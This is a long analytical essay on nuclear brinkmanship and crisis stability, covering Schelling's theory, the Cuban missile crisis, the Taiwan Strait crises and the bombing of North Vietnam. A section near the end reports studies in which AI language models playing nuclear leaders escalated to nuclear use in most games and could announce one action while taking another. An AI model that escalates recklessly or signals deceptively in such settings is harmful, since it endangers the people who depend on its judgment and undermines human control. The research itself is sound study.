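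Later work has taken up the same trade-off. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models states willing to fight a conventional war even though it might escalate by accident into a nuclear exchange. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with less of this danger by threatening a limited conventional operation, provided the operation can succeed without crossing the thresholds the state wants to respect. Such a threat works because the attacker might succeed, whereas the kind Schelling described might work even if the attacker expected to lose.

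Missile defences can also change how much risk a government will accept. In *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, Powell concluded that a small hostile state would be more likely to back down in a crisis if the United States could shoot down some of that state's missiles, but that the risk of a nuclear attack on the United States could also rise.

Both could be true under the formula. If a defence halved the loss in a disaster, from 1,000 to 500, a government that would lose 20 by conceding could tolerate a risk of 4 percent instead of 2. It could push harder and win more often, but doing so would also make disaster more likely.

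### Cuba, October 1962

Scholars most often explain brinkmanship with the Cuban missile crisis. In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly began installing missiles in Cuba that could hit Washington, with longer-range ones to follow. Kennedy saw photographs of the sites on 16 October and gathered a group of advisers. At first they seriously discussed only air strikes and an invasion, according to *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2019). Over the next few days most of them came to support a naval blockade. They called it a quarantine because international law required a declaration of war for a blockade. Kennedy announced it on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

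Kennedy's blockade could not remove the missiles already in Cuba, but it created a risk that ships would clash, hawks at home would gain influence or an officer would do something rash. The risk would last as long as the missiles stayed. Dixit and his co-authors argue that this risk was Kennedy's real threat, since Khrushchev would not have believed that Kennedy would deliberately start a nuclear war.

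On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their own missiles from Turkey. Kennedy secretly offered both, on condition that the Soviets never mentioned the Turkish part in public, and demanded an answer within a day. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he was dismantling the missiles.

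Both leaders deliberately took some of the risks. Kennedy imposed the blockade although he put the chance of war at 20 percent on the day it took effect. He also ordered plans for an air strike and called up air force reserves. Khrushchev's government let some ships sail on towards the blockade. It told its commander in Cuba to prepare for combat and, if the Americans attacked, to use everything except nuclear weapons. Each side also tried to limit the danger. The Soviets stopped the ships carrying the most sensitive cargo, and the Americans let a tanker through without boarding it.

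Other risks were unknown to one or both leaders. On 27 October the crew of a Soviet submarine, under American pressure to surface, considered firing a nuclear torpedo that the US Navy did not know the submarine carried. A crew member said in 2002 that three officers had to agree to fire and one, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. An American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and a Soviet officer in Cuba shot down another after reading his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Dixit and colleagues report that the US Air Force general Curtis LeMay sent nuclear bombers past their usual turning points towards Soviet airspace without Kennedy's knowledge.

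Brinkmanship depends on a risk that both sides can see, because a risk that neither leader knows about cannot persuade either of them to give way. In October 1962, at least one side was unaware of much of the danger. The Soviet submarine's nuclear torpedo endangered both countries but gave neither any advantage in the bargaining. The plane shot down over Cuba did affect the bargaining, because Kennedy's advisers heard about it that day and grew more anxious.

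Even the known risks were hard to estimate. Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst in one of the working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war at between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. Kennedy's estimate of 20 percent was at least twenty times as high. Ellsberg later decided that the more senior people had been right, because they knew more about how far events had escaped their control. If informed people on the same side can disagree by this much, a government will struggle to keep the risk below 2 percent, or even 5 percent.

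Dixit, David McAdams and Susan Skeath built a model of the Cuban missile crisis to estimate how dangerous it was. The model has one step for each of the 13 days, and neither side knows how badly the other would suffer in a catastrophe. Governments with the most to fear concede early, so each day without a concession suggests that the opponent has less to fear. The daily risk of catastrophe rises from 1 percent at the start to 50 percent on 26 October and 75 percent on 27 October. On the last day, catastrophe is certain unless one side concedes. In this model, the crisis has nearly a 60 percent chance of ending in catastrophe.

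That number should carry little weight because its inputs are guesses, as Dixit and his co-authors stress. They assume that winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe at worst −10. With those values, even a government with the most to fear could tolerate a risk of about 18 percent. If catastrophe were 100 times as bad as losing, its limit would be only about 2 percent. The model therefore describes governments that are unusually willing to gamble. Its explanation of how a crisis can get worse even when both sides behave sensibly is more convincing, since the opponents who are easiest to frighten back down first.

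The Soviet leadership had resolved by 22 October not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October, two days before the submarine and spy-plane incidents, it was willing to withdraw the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba, though it kept looking for a better deal. The frightening events of 27 October therefore cannot explain why Khrushchev was prepared to retreat, but they may explain why he stopped holding out for better terms. Fear of war clearly influenced both Khrushchev and Kennedy, but Kennedy's concession over Turkey makes it hard to treat the result as a simple victory for the leader more willing to risk war.

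The crisis also shows why brinkmanship requires assurance. A government that raises the risk must be able to lower it quickly when the other side complies. LeMay still wanted to attack Cuba after Khrushchev had given in. If the Soviets had believed that Kennedy could not restrain generals like him, they would have had little reason to withdraw the missiles.

### A nuclear explosion as a message

Schelling had recommended a far more dangerous way of raising the risk the year before, when the Soviets were again challenging the Western position in Berlin. His memorandum *Nuclear Strategy in the Berlin Crisis*, dated 5 July 1961, reached Kennedy later that month. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, noted that it had made a "deep impression" on the president.

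Schelling thought that an early threat of all-out nuclear attack was not believable enough, and that using nuclear weapons to win a battle in Germany made little sense because the fighting would either pause or grow into a general war. He advised the government to plan instead for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining". Any nuclear weapons it used should show the Soviet leaders that the danger had risen, and destroying a target would be incidental. He wrote that success would depend on "how well we manage the level of risk".

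In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Gavin is alarmed by this advice. As he reads it, the United States should have been ready to explode a nuclear weapon on Soviet territory purely to show resolve, presumably after it had started losing a conventional fight. The Soviets might have mistaken this message for the start of a full attack and responded with everything they had.

Paul Nitze, a veteran American official who had worked on nuclear policy, made a similar objection in a 1983 interview, calling the use of nuclear weapons to send messages "kind of a mug's game". If the Americans used three weapons, he said, the Soviets might use six, and the Americans would then use twelve. He argued that someone would eventually decide that sending messages was pointless and that it was better to strike first with full force.

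Schelling could have replied that this danger gave the threat its force, since a nuclear explosion that everyone knew would lead no further would frighten nobody. He also expected that the Soviets might answer with a few weapons of their own. But Nitze's objection is serious, because the first explosion might carry a much higher risk than Schelling's method allowed. If it had a 10 percent chance of starting a general war, the average loss under the payoffs used earlier would be 100, twice what the more determined government would lose by conceding. Nobody had any experience from which to estimate the real probability.

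### Can leaders manipulate chance at all?

A more basic objection is that a stray plane or a sunken ship cannot lead to nuclear war unless someone decides to launch missiles. Leaders who remain calm and keep control of their weapons can always refuse to launch. Powell argued in 1985 that between rational leaders with secure forces, limited attacks would stay limited and there would be nothing to leave to chance.

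In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott agree that this is a gap in Schelling's theory, but they think human psychology fills it. A leader may choose nuclear war even when it is irrational, out of rage, humiliation or a desire for revenge. Because the opponent can't be sure this won't happen, the uncertainty that makes the threat believable can come from the leader's own choice.

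A crisis might get out of control in three ways. A leader may overreact to an accident, he may lose control of himself when the other side provokes or humiliates him, or his subordinates may do something he did not order, which the opponent mistakes for a deliberate attack. During the Cuban missile crisis, for example, the officer who shot down an American plane did not start a war, because Kennedy still had to decide how to respond. A different president, or Kennedy himself with less sleep, might have responded differently.

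This helps to explain how a leader can gain an advantage without being reckless. He may trust his own self-control but doubt his opponent's. If both leaders think this way, both have reason to be careful, even if neither would choose a nuclear war. The risk is also harder to manage, because a government cannot know precisely how much humiliation a foreign leader will bear. McDermott (2026) adds that new weapons, including hypersonic missiles and weapons that use AI, make misperception more likely and leave leaders less time to think. No crisis has yet ended in nuclear war, so nobody can check how often a frightened or angry leader would start one.

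The target may also have good reason to resist even when it takes the risk seriously. *Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information and Risk Preference* (Hwang 2025) models a crisis in which one side makes a series of demands and the target can accept or reject each one. In this model, a target that accepts a bad offer reveals its weakness, and later offers will be no better and may be worse. The target therefore has an incentive to refuse the first bad offer, and brinkmanship usually fails. The target may do better still by announcing in advance that it will not consider any offer below a certain level.

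This resembles the finding, described earlier, that countries that yield are more likely to face new challenges. In the formula, the prospect of further demands increases the target's loss from conceding. Suppose that giving up something worth 20 would lead to two more demands of the same size. The target would then stand to lose 60 and could tolerate a risk of 6 percent instead of 2. A coercer that considered only the object in dispute would badly underestimate how much risk the target would accept.

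However, Hwang's model fits trade disputes and strikes better than nuclear crises. In the model, a "disaster" is one round in which both sides get nothing, after which they go on bargaining. Rejecting an offer to protect its reputation can make sense for a target that expects to survive until the next offer, but it might not survive a nuclear war. Hwang also finds that brinkmanship occurs only when the side making the demands is relatively fond of risk, which is an uncomfortable but possible assumption about a nuclear power.

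Schelling's chapter on the threat that leaves something to chance does take people into account, despite the charge that he left them out. It mentions panic, madness and the emotional limits of leaders under strain. It also explains why even a sensible government makes decisions imperfectly. What it decides in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies are ready and how forcefully somebody argues. For the threat to work, the final decision only has to be "not altogether" under the leader's control. Pauly and McDermott develop Schelling's idea and say much more than he did about how emotions might work.

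Schelling could also say that leaders can manipulate a risk without knowing its exact probability. A government knows that moving its ships closer to the enemy's makes a clash more likely and that pulling them back makes it less likely. A coercer can reduce the other side's fear of further demands by offering something in return. Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba gave Khrushchev a reason to think that withdrawing the missiles would not lead to further demands.

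That argument defends brinkmanship reasonably well as an account of how nuclear powers put pressure on each other, but less well as a policy. A government may know that it is raising the risk without knowing whether it has gone from 1 percent to 2 or from 1 to 20. It also cannot lower a risk it has not noticed. Kennedy, for example, could tell his navy to let a tanker pass, but he could not take precautions against a torpedo he did not know about.

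## When can a crisis lead to a war that neither side wants?

A government that practises brinkmanship raises the risk of war on purpose. But two governments that both want peace could also end up at war if each fears that the other is about to attack and that whoever is hit first will suffer most. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and he introduced it in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a story about a burglary.

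Two nuclear powers can end up in a war that neither wants if a surprise attack could destroy most of the weapons that the victim would use to retaliate. They have the same problem as a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot. Each man then has a reason to fire first in self-defence, even though the other would also fire only in self-defence.

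### How frightened must a government be?

A simple rule gives a rough answer. Suppose that peace costs a government nothing and that being struck first costs it *b*. Striking first costs it *a*, which is less than *b* because the strike destroys some of the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. If the government puts the chance that the other side is about to attack at *p*, waiting costs it *p* × *b* on average, while striking costs it *a* whatever the other side was planning. It does better to strike when

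*p* > *a*/*b*

If *b* is 100 and *a* is 20, the government strikes once it puts the chance of attack above 20 percent. At 25 percent, it would start a nuclear war even though it thought the other side would probably not attack.

If both sides have forces that can survive a first strike, striking first prevents little of the retaliation. This raises *a* to 90, so the government strikes only if it puts the chance of attack above 90 percent. A troop movement that raised its estimate from 10 percent to 30 percent would lead to war in the first case but not in the second. The closer *a* comes to *b*, the closer the two sides are to what strategists call crisis stability, in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears war.

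The rule assumes that the government decides once and cannot wait an hour to learn more. It also assumes that a first strike leads to the same losses whether or not an attack was coming, that the government knows *a* and *b*, and that it cares only about average losses. Most leaders would presumably want far more certainty before they killed millions of people, so the 20 percent is not a realistic threshold. The rule is still useful for showing that the more a government can reduce its losses by striking first, the less evidence it needs before it strikes.

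In Schelling's own model, both sides choose whether to attack. He gave peace a value of 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5 and a simultaneous attack 0. He also gave each side some chance of attacking without good reason, through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war. If that chance is 20 percent for each side, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

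One dangerous state is enough to cause a war. Suppose one side has an 80 percent chance of attacking without good reason and the other only 20 percent. The calmer side does better by attacking. The more dangerous side would still prefer peace, but it can see that the calmer side will attack, so it attacks too.

Schelling asked whether a small fear of attack could grow as each side worried about the other's worry. He found that it could not if both governments calculate coolly and know the basic chances of an attack. Either the original danger is large enough to make one side attack, in which case both do, or it is too small and worrying about the other side's worry adds nothing to it.

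### How fear can grow

Fear grows if people shoot because they are nervous. The burglar sees the householder's hand shake and becomes more nervous, which frightens the householder further. Suppose each man would have a 5 percent chance of firing if the other were perfectly calm, and each percentage point in the other man's chance adds half a point to his own. Both chances settle at 10 percent, because 5 plus half of 10 is 10. If each point added nine-tenths of a point, they would settle at 50 percent. These numbers are invented, but Schelling described this process and called it a "multiplier" effect.

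A government can behave in much the same way without losing its nerve, because any warning system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. A government that becomes more afraid of missing a real attack will demand less evidence before it responds, which makes it more likely to go to war over a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

Schelling showed that two such governments could both gain by making their warning systems less sensitive. But neither could check that the other had done so, because the sensitivity depends partly on how long officials will wait to be sure. He thought improving the systems was more practical, and that a rich country might sensibly pay to improve its opponent's. He compared the two sides to business partners who don't quite trust each other and keep separate padlocks on their vault, and said that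 if one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

Anger may also push a crisis towards war. Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, argues that insults and small attacks can make an opponent more willing to escalate by making people angry and concerned for their honour. Cho draws on a survey experiment and on Chinese sources about the border conflicts with India in 1962 and the Soviet Union in 1969. During the Cuban missile crisis, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued for a blockade partly because a sudden air strike might provoke a Soviet response that led to general war. Secure missiles reduce what a government can gain by striking first, but they do little to prevent escalation by a leader who wants revenge.

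### Why each side should want the other's missiles to be safe

Schelling concluded from the fear of surprise attack that the United States should want both its own nuclear forces and the Soviet Union's to be safe. If American missiles could not destroy Soviet ones, Moscow would have less reason to expect an American attack and less reason to launch in a hurry, so Washington could worry less about a Soviet attack.

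Schelling compared an unsafe nuclear balance to a gunfight in the Old West in which either man could kill the other, but the one who shot first might survive. If both were sure of living long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first.

Schelling's reasoning reversed some ordinary ideas about defence. He called a weapon "profoundly defensive" if it could kill people but could not damage the enemy's missiles and bombers, because it gave its owner no reason to strike first. He considered a missile accurate enough to destroy other missiles more dangerous to peace, even if it spared cities. Secrecy could be harmful too. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed letting each superpower inspect the other from the air. Schelling liked the idea because a government that is not planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to be able to see that.

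The same reasoning counts against missile defence. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that an enemy had left after a first strike. Suppose that a defence reduced its owner's losses from 100 to 80 if the enemy struck first, and from 90 to 40 if the owner did. The owner would then strike first if it thought an enemy attack was more than 50 percent likely, instead of more than 90 percent. Even if the owner had built the defence only to protect its people, the other side would have more reason to fear an attack and might build more missiles in response.

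According to *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, Francis Gavin's essay on Schelling, these ideas were arguably the intellectual basis for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to build nationwide missile defences. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Schelling later described the thinking behind such policies as "sensible, simple, and effective".

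Gavin doubts that the treaty was necessary. Some strategists, including Albert Wohlstetter of RAND, thought the nuclear balance was delicate. Others thought a few surviving weapons would deter anyone, and if they were right, extra missiles and imperfect defences hardly mattered. Few American experts expected the Soviet defensive system, Galosh, to work, so Washington might have done better to let Moscow waste money on it. Gavin adds that until quite recently even China seemed fairly relaxed about facing two rivals with much larger arsenals.

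The treaty also left each side free to threaten the other's missiles by other means. The United States then spent enormous sums on weapons such as the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, whose accuracy made them better at destroying the forces that were supposed to survive an attack. This weakens the treaty's record, but by Schelling's own reasoning the problem is what the treaty left out.

The disagreement is about how many weapons must survive for *a* to be close to *b*. If the prospect of losing one or two cities is enough to deter a government, very few need to survive, and the balance was probably more stable than Wohlstetter feared. But a state with a small arsenal may doubt that even those few would survive. That doubt matters in Korea, where both sides have plans to strike first, and over Taiwan, where a conventional war could endanger Chinese nuclear missiles.

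### Does safety from nuclear war encourage smaller wars?

By making nuclear war less likely, secure forces may have the unwelcome side effect of making smaller clashes safer to start. This is the stability–instability paradox, which the American political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965 and Powell's model addressed.

Suppose a government would gain 10 by seizing an island and lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If the seizure has a 2 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the expected loss is 20 and the island is not worth taking. If secure forces reduce that chance to 0.5 percent, the expected loss is 5 and the island is worth taking. Secure forces make each clash safer, but they also lead the government to risk nuclear war in a clash it would otherwise have avoided.

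How much this matters depends on the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which acts not meant to escalate a war do so anyway. A government that thinks commanders might lose control should be cautious, however secure the missiles are. As Gavin points out, it also matters whether governments use brinkmanship in these smaller crises, which would restore some of the danger that secure forces had removed.

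The history of the Cold War fits Snyder's argument only loosely. The superpowers reached an understanding over Europe in 1963, while the United States still had a large nuclear advantage. Their relations broke down in the 1970s, after the arms treaties had confirmed that each could destroy the other. Gavin is right not to claim that nuclear stability caused the breakdown, because the two governments had many other disputes.

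Snyder's paradox is especially awkward for a state that has promised to defend an ally. The state wants its opponent to believe that a small attack on the ally might lead to nuclear war, but it also wants to prevent such a war.

### Can a state seek both stability and coercion?

Gavin thinks Schelling never resolved this conflict between reducing the danger of war and exploiting it. The Berlin memo dates from the same year as Schelling's book on arms control. Even Robert Jervis, a political scientist sympathetic to Schelling, noticed the problem. Schelling warned in his work on arms control that a state might start a war by failing to reassure its opponent, but in his work on deterrence he warned that it might invite one by looking weak.

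Schelling was not unusual in this, since the historian Marc Trachtenberg found the same tension in all the leading strategists of the period. Gavin thinks these strategists paid too much attention to weapons and too little to politics. In his account, a political bargain settled the Berlin crisis. The United States agreed to keep West Germany from getting its own nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union stopped demanding changes in West Berlin.

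Schelling's two aims are easier to reconcile than Gavin allows, because they concern different risks. Secure forces reduce what a government can gain by deliberately striking first. They do not remove the risk that a limited fight will get out of control, and brinkmanship relies on that risk. Similarly, the climbers on Schelling's slope could agree to leave their guns at home, but one could still frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge.

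But the distinction is hard to maintain in a serious crisis. A government that puts its bombers on alert to show resolve is also doing what it would do before an attack. Its opponent may become more willing to concede, but it may also decide that an attack is more likely and prepare to strike first. Gavin's criticism is strongest here, because the government cannot choose which effect its signal will have.

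### 1914, Pearl Harbor and false alarms

Gavin also argues that Schelling and his colleagues feared accidental war because they misunderstood how earlier wars began. In 1961 a panel led by Schelling reported that surprise attack, accidental war and miscalculation made up "the problem of general war". On this view, the main danger came from weapons and the plans for using them, and what the governments were quarrelling about mattered little.

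Most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political decisions, Gavin writes, but Schelling's generation believed that the need to mobilise quickly had forced Europe into a war that nobody wanted. Strategists also took Pearl Harbor as proof that an attack could come without warning. But before the attack, the United States had demanded that Japan renounce its alliance with Germany and Italy and give up its conquests in China and Southeast Asia. Both governments understood that these demands made war very likely. The war itself was no great surprise, though the Americans were surprised that Japan attacked Hawaii, because an attack on the Philippines had seemed more likely.

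Gavin is persuasive about how these wars began, but his examples are weaker evidence against the fear of surprise attack than he suggests. In the rule above, *p* depends mainly on politics, while *a* and *b* depend largely on weapons. A quarrel can make a government expect war, and its weapons can then give it a reason to strike first. Japan's attack on the American fleet, which opened a war Japan expected, fits that pattern reasonably well.

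False alarms are better evidence than either of these cases of how a leader might act with only a few minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real. In November 1979, screens at the headquarters of North American air defence showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked their satellites and radars and found nothing. In September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflected off clouds had apparently triggered the warning.

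Such mistakes still happened after the Cold War. In January 1995 Russian radar crews thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile from a submarine, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would need to order a nuclear launch. Norway had announced the rocket launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

Nobody launched a missile in any of these cases, which supports Gavin's argument. People doubted the warnings, partly because an attack made little sense at the time. Petrov thought a real attack would involve many more missiles than his screen showed. Still, the false alarms show that fear of accidental war does not rest only on bad history. Military systems on both sides reported nonexistent attacks when modern weapons were ready to fire.

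The same alarm would also be more dangerous in a crisis. Suppose an alarm is six times as likely to sound during an attack as at other times. A government that had put the chance of attack at 1 percent would raise its estimate to about 6 percent, while one that had put it at 20 percent would raise its estimate to 60 percent. The second government would strike if its forces were vulnerable and its threshold for striking were 20 percent, but it would wait if its forces were secure and its threshold were 90 percent.

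Better political relations make an alarm less dangerous, as Gavin argues, and so do secure forces, as Schelling argues. During the Cuban missile crisis, a false warning like the one in 1979 would have been much more dangerous because many officials already thought war was close.

### AI in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI language models behave in nuclear crises. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers, in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and they could announce one action but take another. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 95 percent of the games. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent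 de-escalated only 25 percent of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Three games reached all-out nuclear war, though in two of them a rule that simulated accidents had turned a lesser choice into a full attack.

The design explains some of this aggression. Players generally gained territory by escalating further than their opponents, and two of the three all-out attacks came in a scenario where both sides were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and newer models have since replaced the three that played. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, got very different results by asking eight models multiple-choice questions, with no opponent to beat. In crisis scenarios the models chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer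 than 2 percent of answers, although they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases, so its advice would be a poor guide in a crisis, whether aggressive or not.

Jensen and colleagues report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that humans will control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed this in November 2024. After Donald Trump and Xi met in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement from the talks included such an agreement. Human control would not remove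 the danger, because a leader may rely on AI to work out what is happening. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. If an AI system mistook an exercise for an attack, a president with full control of the weapons could still order a launch in response.

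## Have such threats worked in practice?

American leaders practised brinkmanship in Asia before Schelling wrote about it. In January 1956 *Life* magazine published an interview with John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, under the headline "How Dulles Averted War". Dulles said that he and the president had gone to the verge of war over Korea in 1953, Indochina in 1954 and Taiwan in 1954–55, and that the enemy had backed down each time. He called the ability to reach the verge without going to war "the necessary art".

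Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat who had lost to Eisenhower in 1952 and would soon lose to him again, accused Dulles of "boasting of his brinkmanship", and the word came into common use. In Arms Control Wonk's *Thomas Schelling* (2017), the nuclear analyst Joshua Pollack credits Stevenson with coining it. In Pollack's view, Schelling watched governments practice brinkmanship and tried to define it more clearly, but he neither named nor inspired it.

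Dulles had aimed all three threats at China, which then had no nuclear weapons, although its Soviet ally did. He admitted that their effect would be clear only once the enemy's records became public, but he thought it "a pretty fair inference" that they had worked. Historians can now read many of those records, and the inference looks much weaker.

### Korea and Indochina

By early 1953 the Korean War was a stalemate. The armistice talks had stalled over prisoners of war, because China and North Korea wanted all their captured soldiers back, including those who did not want to return. They eventually gave way, and the fighting stopped in July. Eisenhower and Dulles later said that nuclear threats had been decisive.

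Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, examined the ways Washington had supposedly conveyed the nuclear threat to Beijing and concluded that none stood up to scrutiny. The best known is a warning that Dulles reportedly gave Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru in May 1953 to pass on to Beijing. Nehru denied doing so.

The timing also casts doubt on the idea that Dulles's threat ended the war. Stalin, who had been content to let the war drag on, died in early March. Within weeks the new Soviet leaders had decided to end it, and China had offered a compromise on the prisoners. Both decisions came before Dulles met Nehru. Eisenhower's advisers did discuss using nuclear weapons that spring, and Chinese leaders already knew the United States had them, so fear of a bigger war may have played some part. But a threat that never reaches its target can't influence it, just as the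 secret doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove* couldn't deter an attack.

President Truman had made the opposite mistake in November 1950, when he said publicly that the United States was considering using nuclear weapons in Korea. His officials quickly took it back. China certainly heard him, but he had not said what China would have to do to avoid an attack, and its armies kept advancing.

Dulles's claim about Indochina is no easier to confirm. In the spring of 1954, Vietnamese communist forces were besieging a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu. Dulles believed that nuclear-armed American aircraft carriers had kept China from joining the war. China did not send an army, but it was already supplying weapons and advisers, and the Vietnamese communists took the garrison without further help. They gained the northern half of Vietnam at the peace conference. China may have held its army back because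 of the carriers or because it saw no need to invade.

### The guns at Quemoy

The Taiwan Strait crises are a better test because the threats were public and fighting took place. Quemoy is a small island within easy artillery range of the Chinese mainland. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept it when they lost the civil war and retreated to Taiwan. Chinese guns began to shell it in September 1954. The following January, Chinese troops captured a smaller Nationalist island farther north, and the US Navy helped Chiang evacuate others nearby.

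In March 1955 Eisenhower and Dulles said publicly that the United States might use nuclear weapons if war broke out in the area, and Eisenhower compared them to bullets. In April the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told a conference of Asian and African governments in Bandung, Indonesia, that China did not want war with the United States and was willing to negotiate. The shelling died down soon afterwards.

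There is little sign that the nuclear threats prevented an invasion. Chinese documents and memoirs published since then suggest that Mao Zedong, the Chinese leader, had no plan to invade Quemoy at that point. He wanted to draw attention to Taiwan and discourage Washington from signing a defence treaty with Chiang, and he told his commanders to avoid fighting Americans. Washington signed the treaty anyway in December 1954. The threats may have made Zhou keener to talk, although he also had good reason to look peaceful to his Asian neighbours.

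The threats also gave China a reason to want its own nuclear weapons. In January 1955, during the crisis, Mao and his colleagues decided to build them. Pollack writes that they found American brinkmanship repulsive and wanted the weapons to nullify it.

In August 1958 China started shelling Quemoy again, much more heavily than before, and tried to cut off its supplies. The United States assembled a large fleet and sent warships to escort the Nationalist supply boats most of the way to the island. It also sent Chiang howitzers that could fire nuclear shells. In September Zhou offered to resume talks. In October China paused the bombardment and then announced that it would shell the island only on alternate days. Some form of this shelling continued until 1979.

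The escorts were a good example of leaving the opponent the last chance to avoid a clash. Once American warships sailed alongside the supply boats, China could starve the island only by risking a fight with the US Navy. Mao ordered his gunners to fire on Nationalist vessels but not American ones, and enough supplies got through. The American threat also left something to chance, because the Americans had not fully decided what they would do if the escorts failed. Their military chiefs expected to need nuclear weapons against a full-scale assault on the island, while Eisenhower insisted on starting with conventional ones and kept the decision about going further for himself.

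It is unclear whether that threat saved Quemoy. Mao seems to have started the bombardment partly to test the Americans and to build enthusiasm at home for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to transform the Chinese economy. By October he had decided that he would rather Chiang kept the island, because a Nationalist army within sight of the mainland tied Taiwan to China. If that army had been confined to Taiwan, the world might have found it easier to accept two separate states. The threat surely deterred China from sinking American ships, but China may not have wanted the island that the Americans thought they were protecting.

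Schelling's examples tend to leave out how a weak ally can use a commitment to bind its protector as well as to deter its enemy. Chiang did this by putting so many of his best soldiers on Quemoy that losing them might have brought down his government. This committed him to defending the island, as Schelling noted, but it also committed the United States, which thought the island had little military value. In April 1955 Eisenhower sent two envoys to persuade Chiang to give up the offshore islands, and Chiang refused. By 1958 he had more troops on Quemoy than before, and American leaders were discussing nuclear war over an island they wished he had abandoned.

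Scholars disagree about what kind of threat this was. Pollack calls the American policy of 1954–55 compellence, because China was already shooting and Washington wanted it to stop. Downes and Glaser classify both crises as deterrence. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the United States was trying to stop a bombardment and to prevent an invasion, and a statement about nuclear weapons could serve either purpose.

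### Bombing North Vietnam

In 1964 the United States threatened to use force against North Vietnam unless it stopped supporting the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South. North Vietnam refused, and in March 1965 American aircraft began a bombing campaign that lasted more than three years. Its planners meant to increase the pressure step by step. Francis Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, describes the aim as sending signals and changing the North's incentives rather than defeating its army. This was compellence almost exactly as Schelling defined it, and it failed. The North kept sending soldiers and supplies south throughout the campaign.

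Scholars dispute how far Schelling was responsible. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defence and one of the main planners, was Schelling's friend and protégé. Gavin argues that the administration was applying Schelling's belief in measured, graduated force, and calls the result one of the most tragic military operations in American history. Pollack agrees that McNaughton tried to apply Schelling's ideas but doubts that they greatly influenced official thinking in general.

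The journalist Fred Kaplan's account complicates the charge. He writes that in 1964 McNaughton asked Schelling to name something North Vietnam would agree to stop doing if the United States demanded it. Washington had to be able to see quickly that the North had stopped, and the North had to be unable to resume as soon as the bombing ended. The two men talked for more than an hour and could not think of anything. Schelling reportedly also said that the bombing would work within a few weeks or not at all.

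If the story is accurate, Schelling saw the central difficulty before the first raid, but that does not fully excuse him. In *Arms and Influence*, published during the bombing, he considered how the United States might use small nuclear weapons in a similar way against China, which had tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964. He thought it might take such weapons "to shock the Chinese into an appreciation that we were serious".

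Schelling's theory explains the failure fairly well. The cost of complying (*c* in the inequality given earlier) was enormous, because North Vietnam's leaders would have had to give up unifying their country. Compliance was also hard to verify and easy to reverse, which are problems Schelling said compellence was prone to. Because the campaign was gradual, the North also had time between steps to move its industry, strengthen its air defences and get used to the bombing.

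Vietnam casts doubt on the idea that officials can adjust violence so finely that the other side reads it as a message. Planners in Washington saw a pause in the bombing as an offer and a new target as a warning, but North Vietnam's leaders mostly saw a country that was bombing them and would not invade. The war is weaker evidence against compellence in general, and it does not refute the idea that compellence can work.

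Richard Nixon tried a more drastic signal after he became president in 1969. He wrote privately to North Vietnamese leader Ho Chi Minh, threatening "measures of great consequence and force" unless there was a breakthrough in the peace talks by 1 November. When Ho rebuffed him, Nixon put American nuclear forces on alert for more than two weeks, hoping that an alarmed Soviet Union would press its ally. Bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew circles over the polar ice cap.

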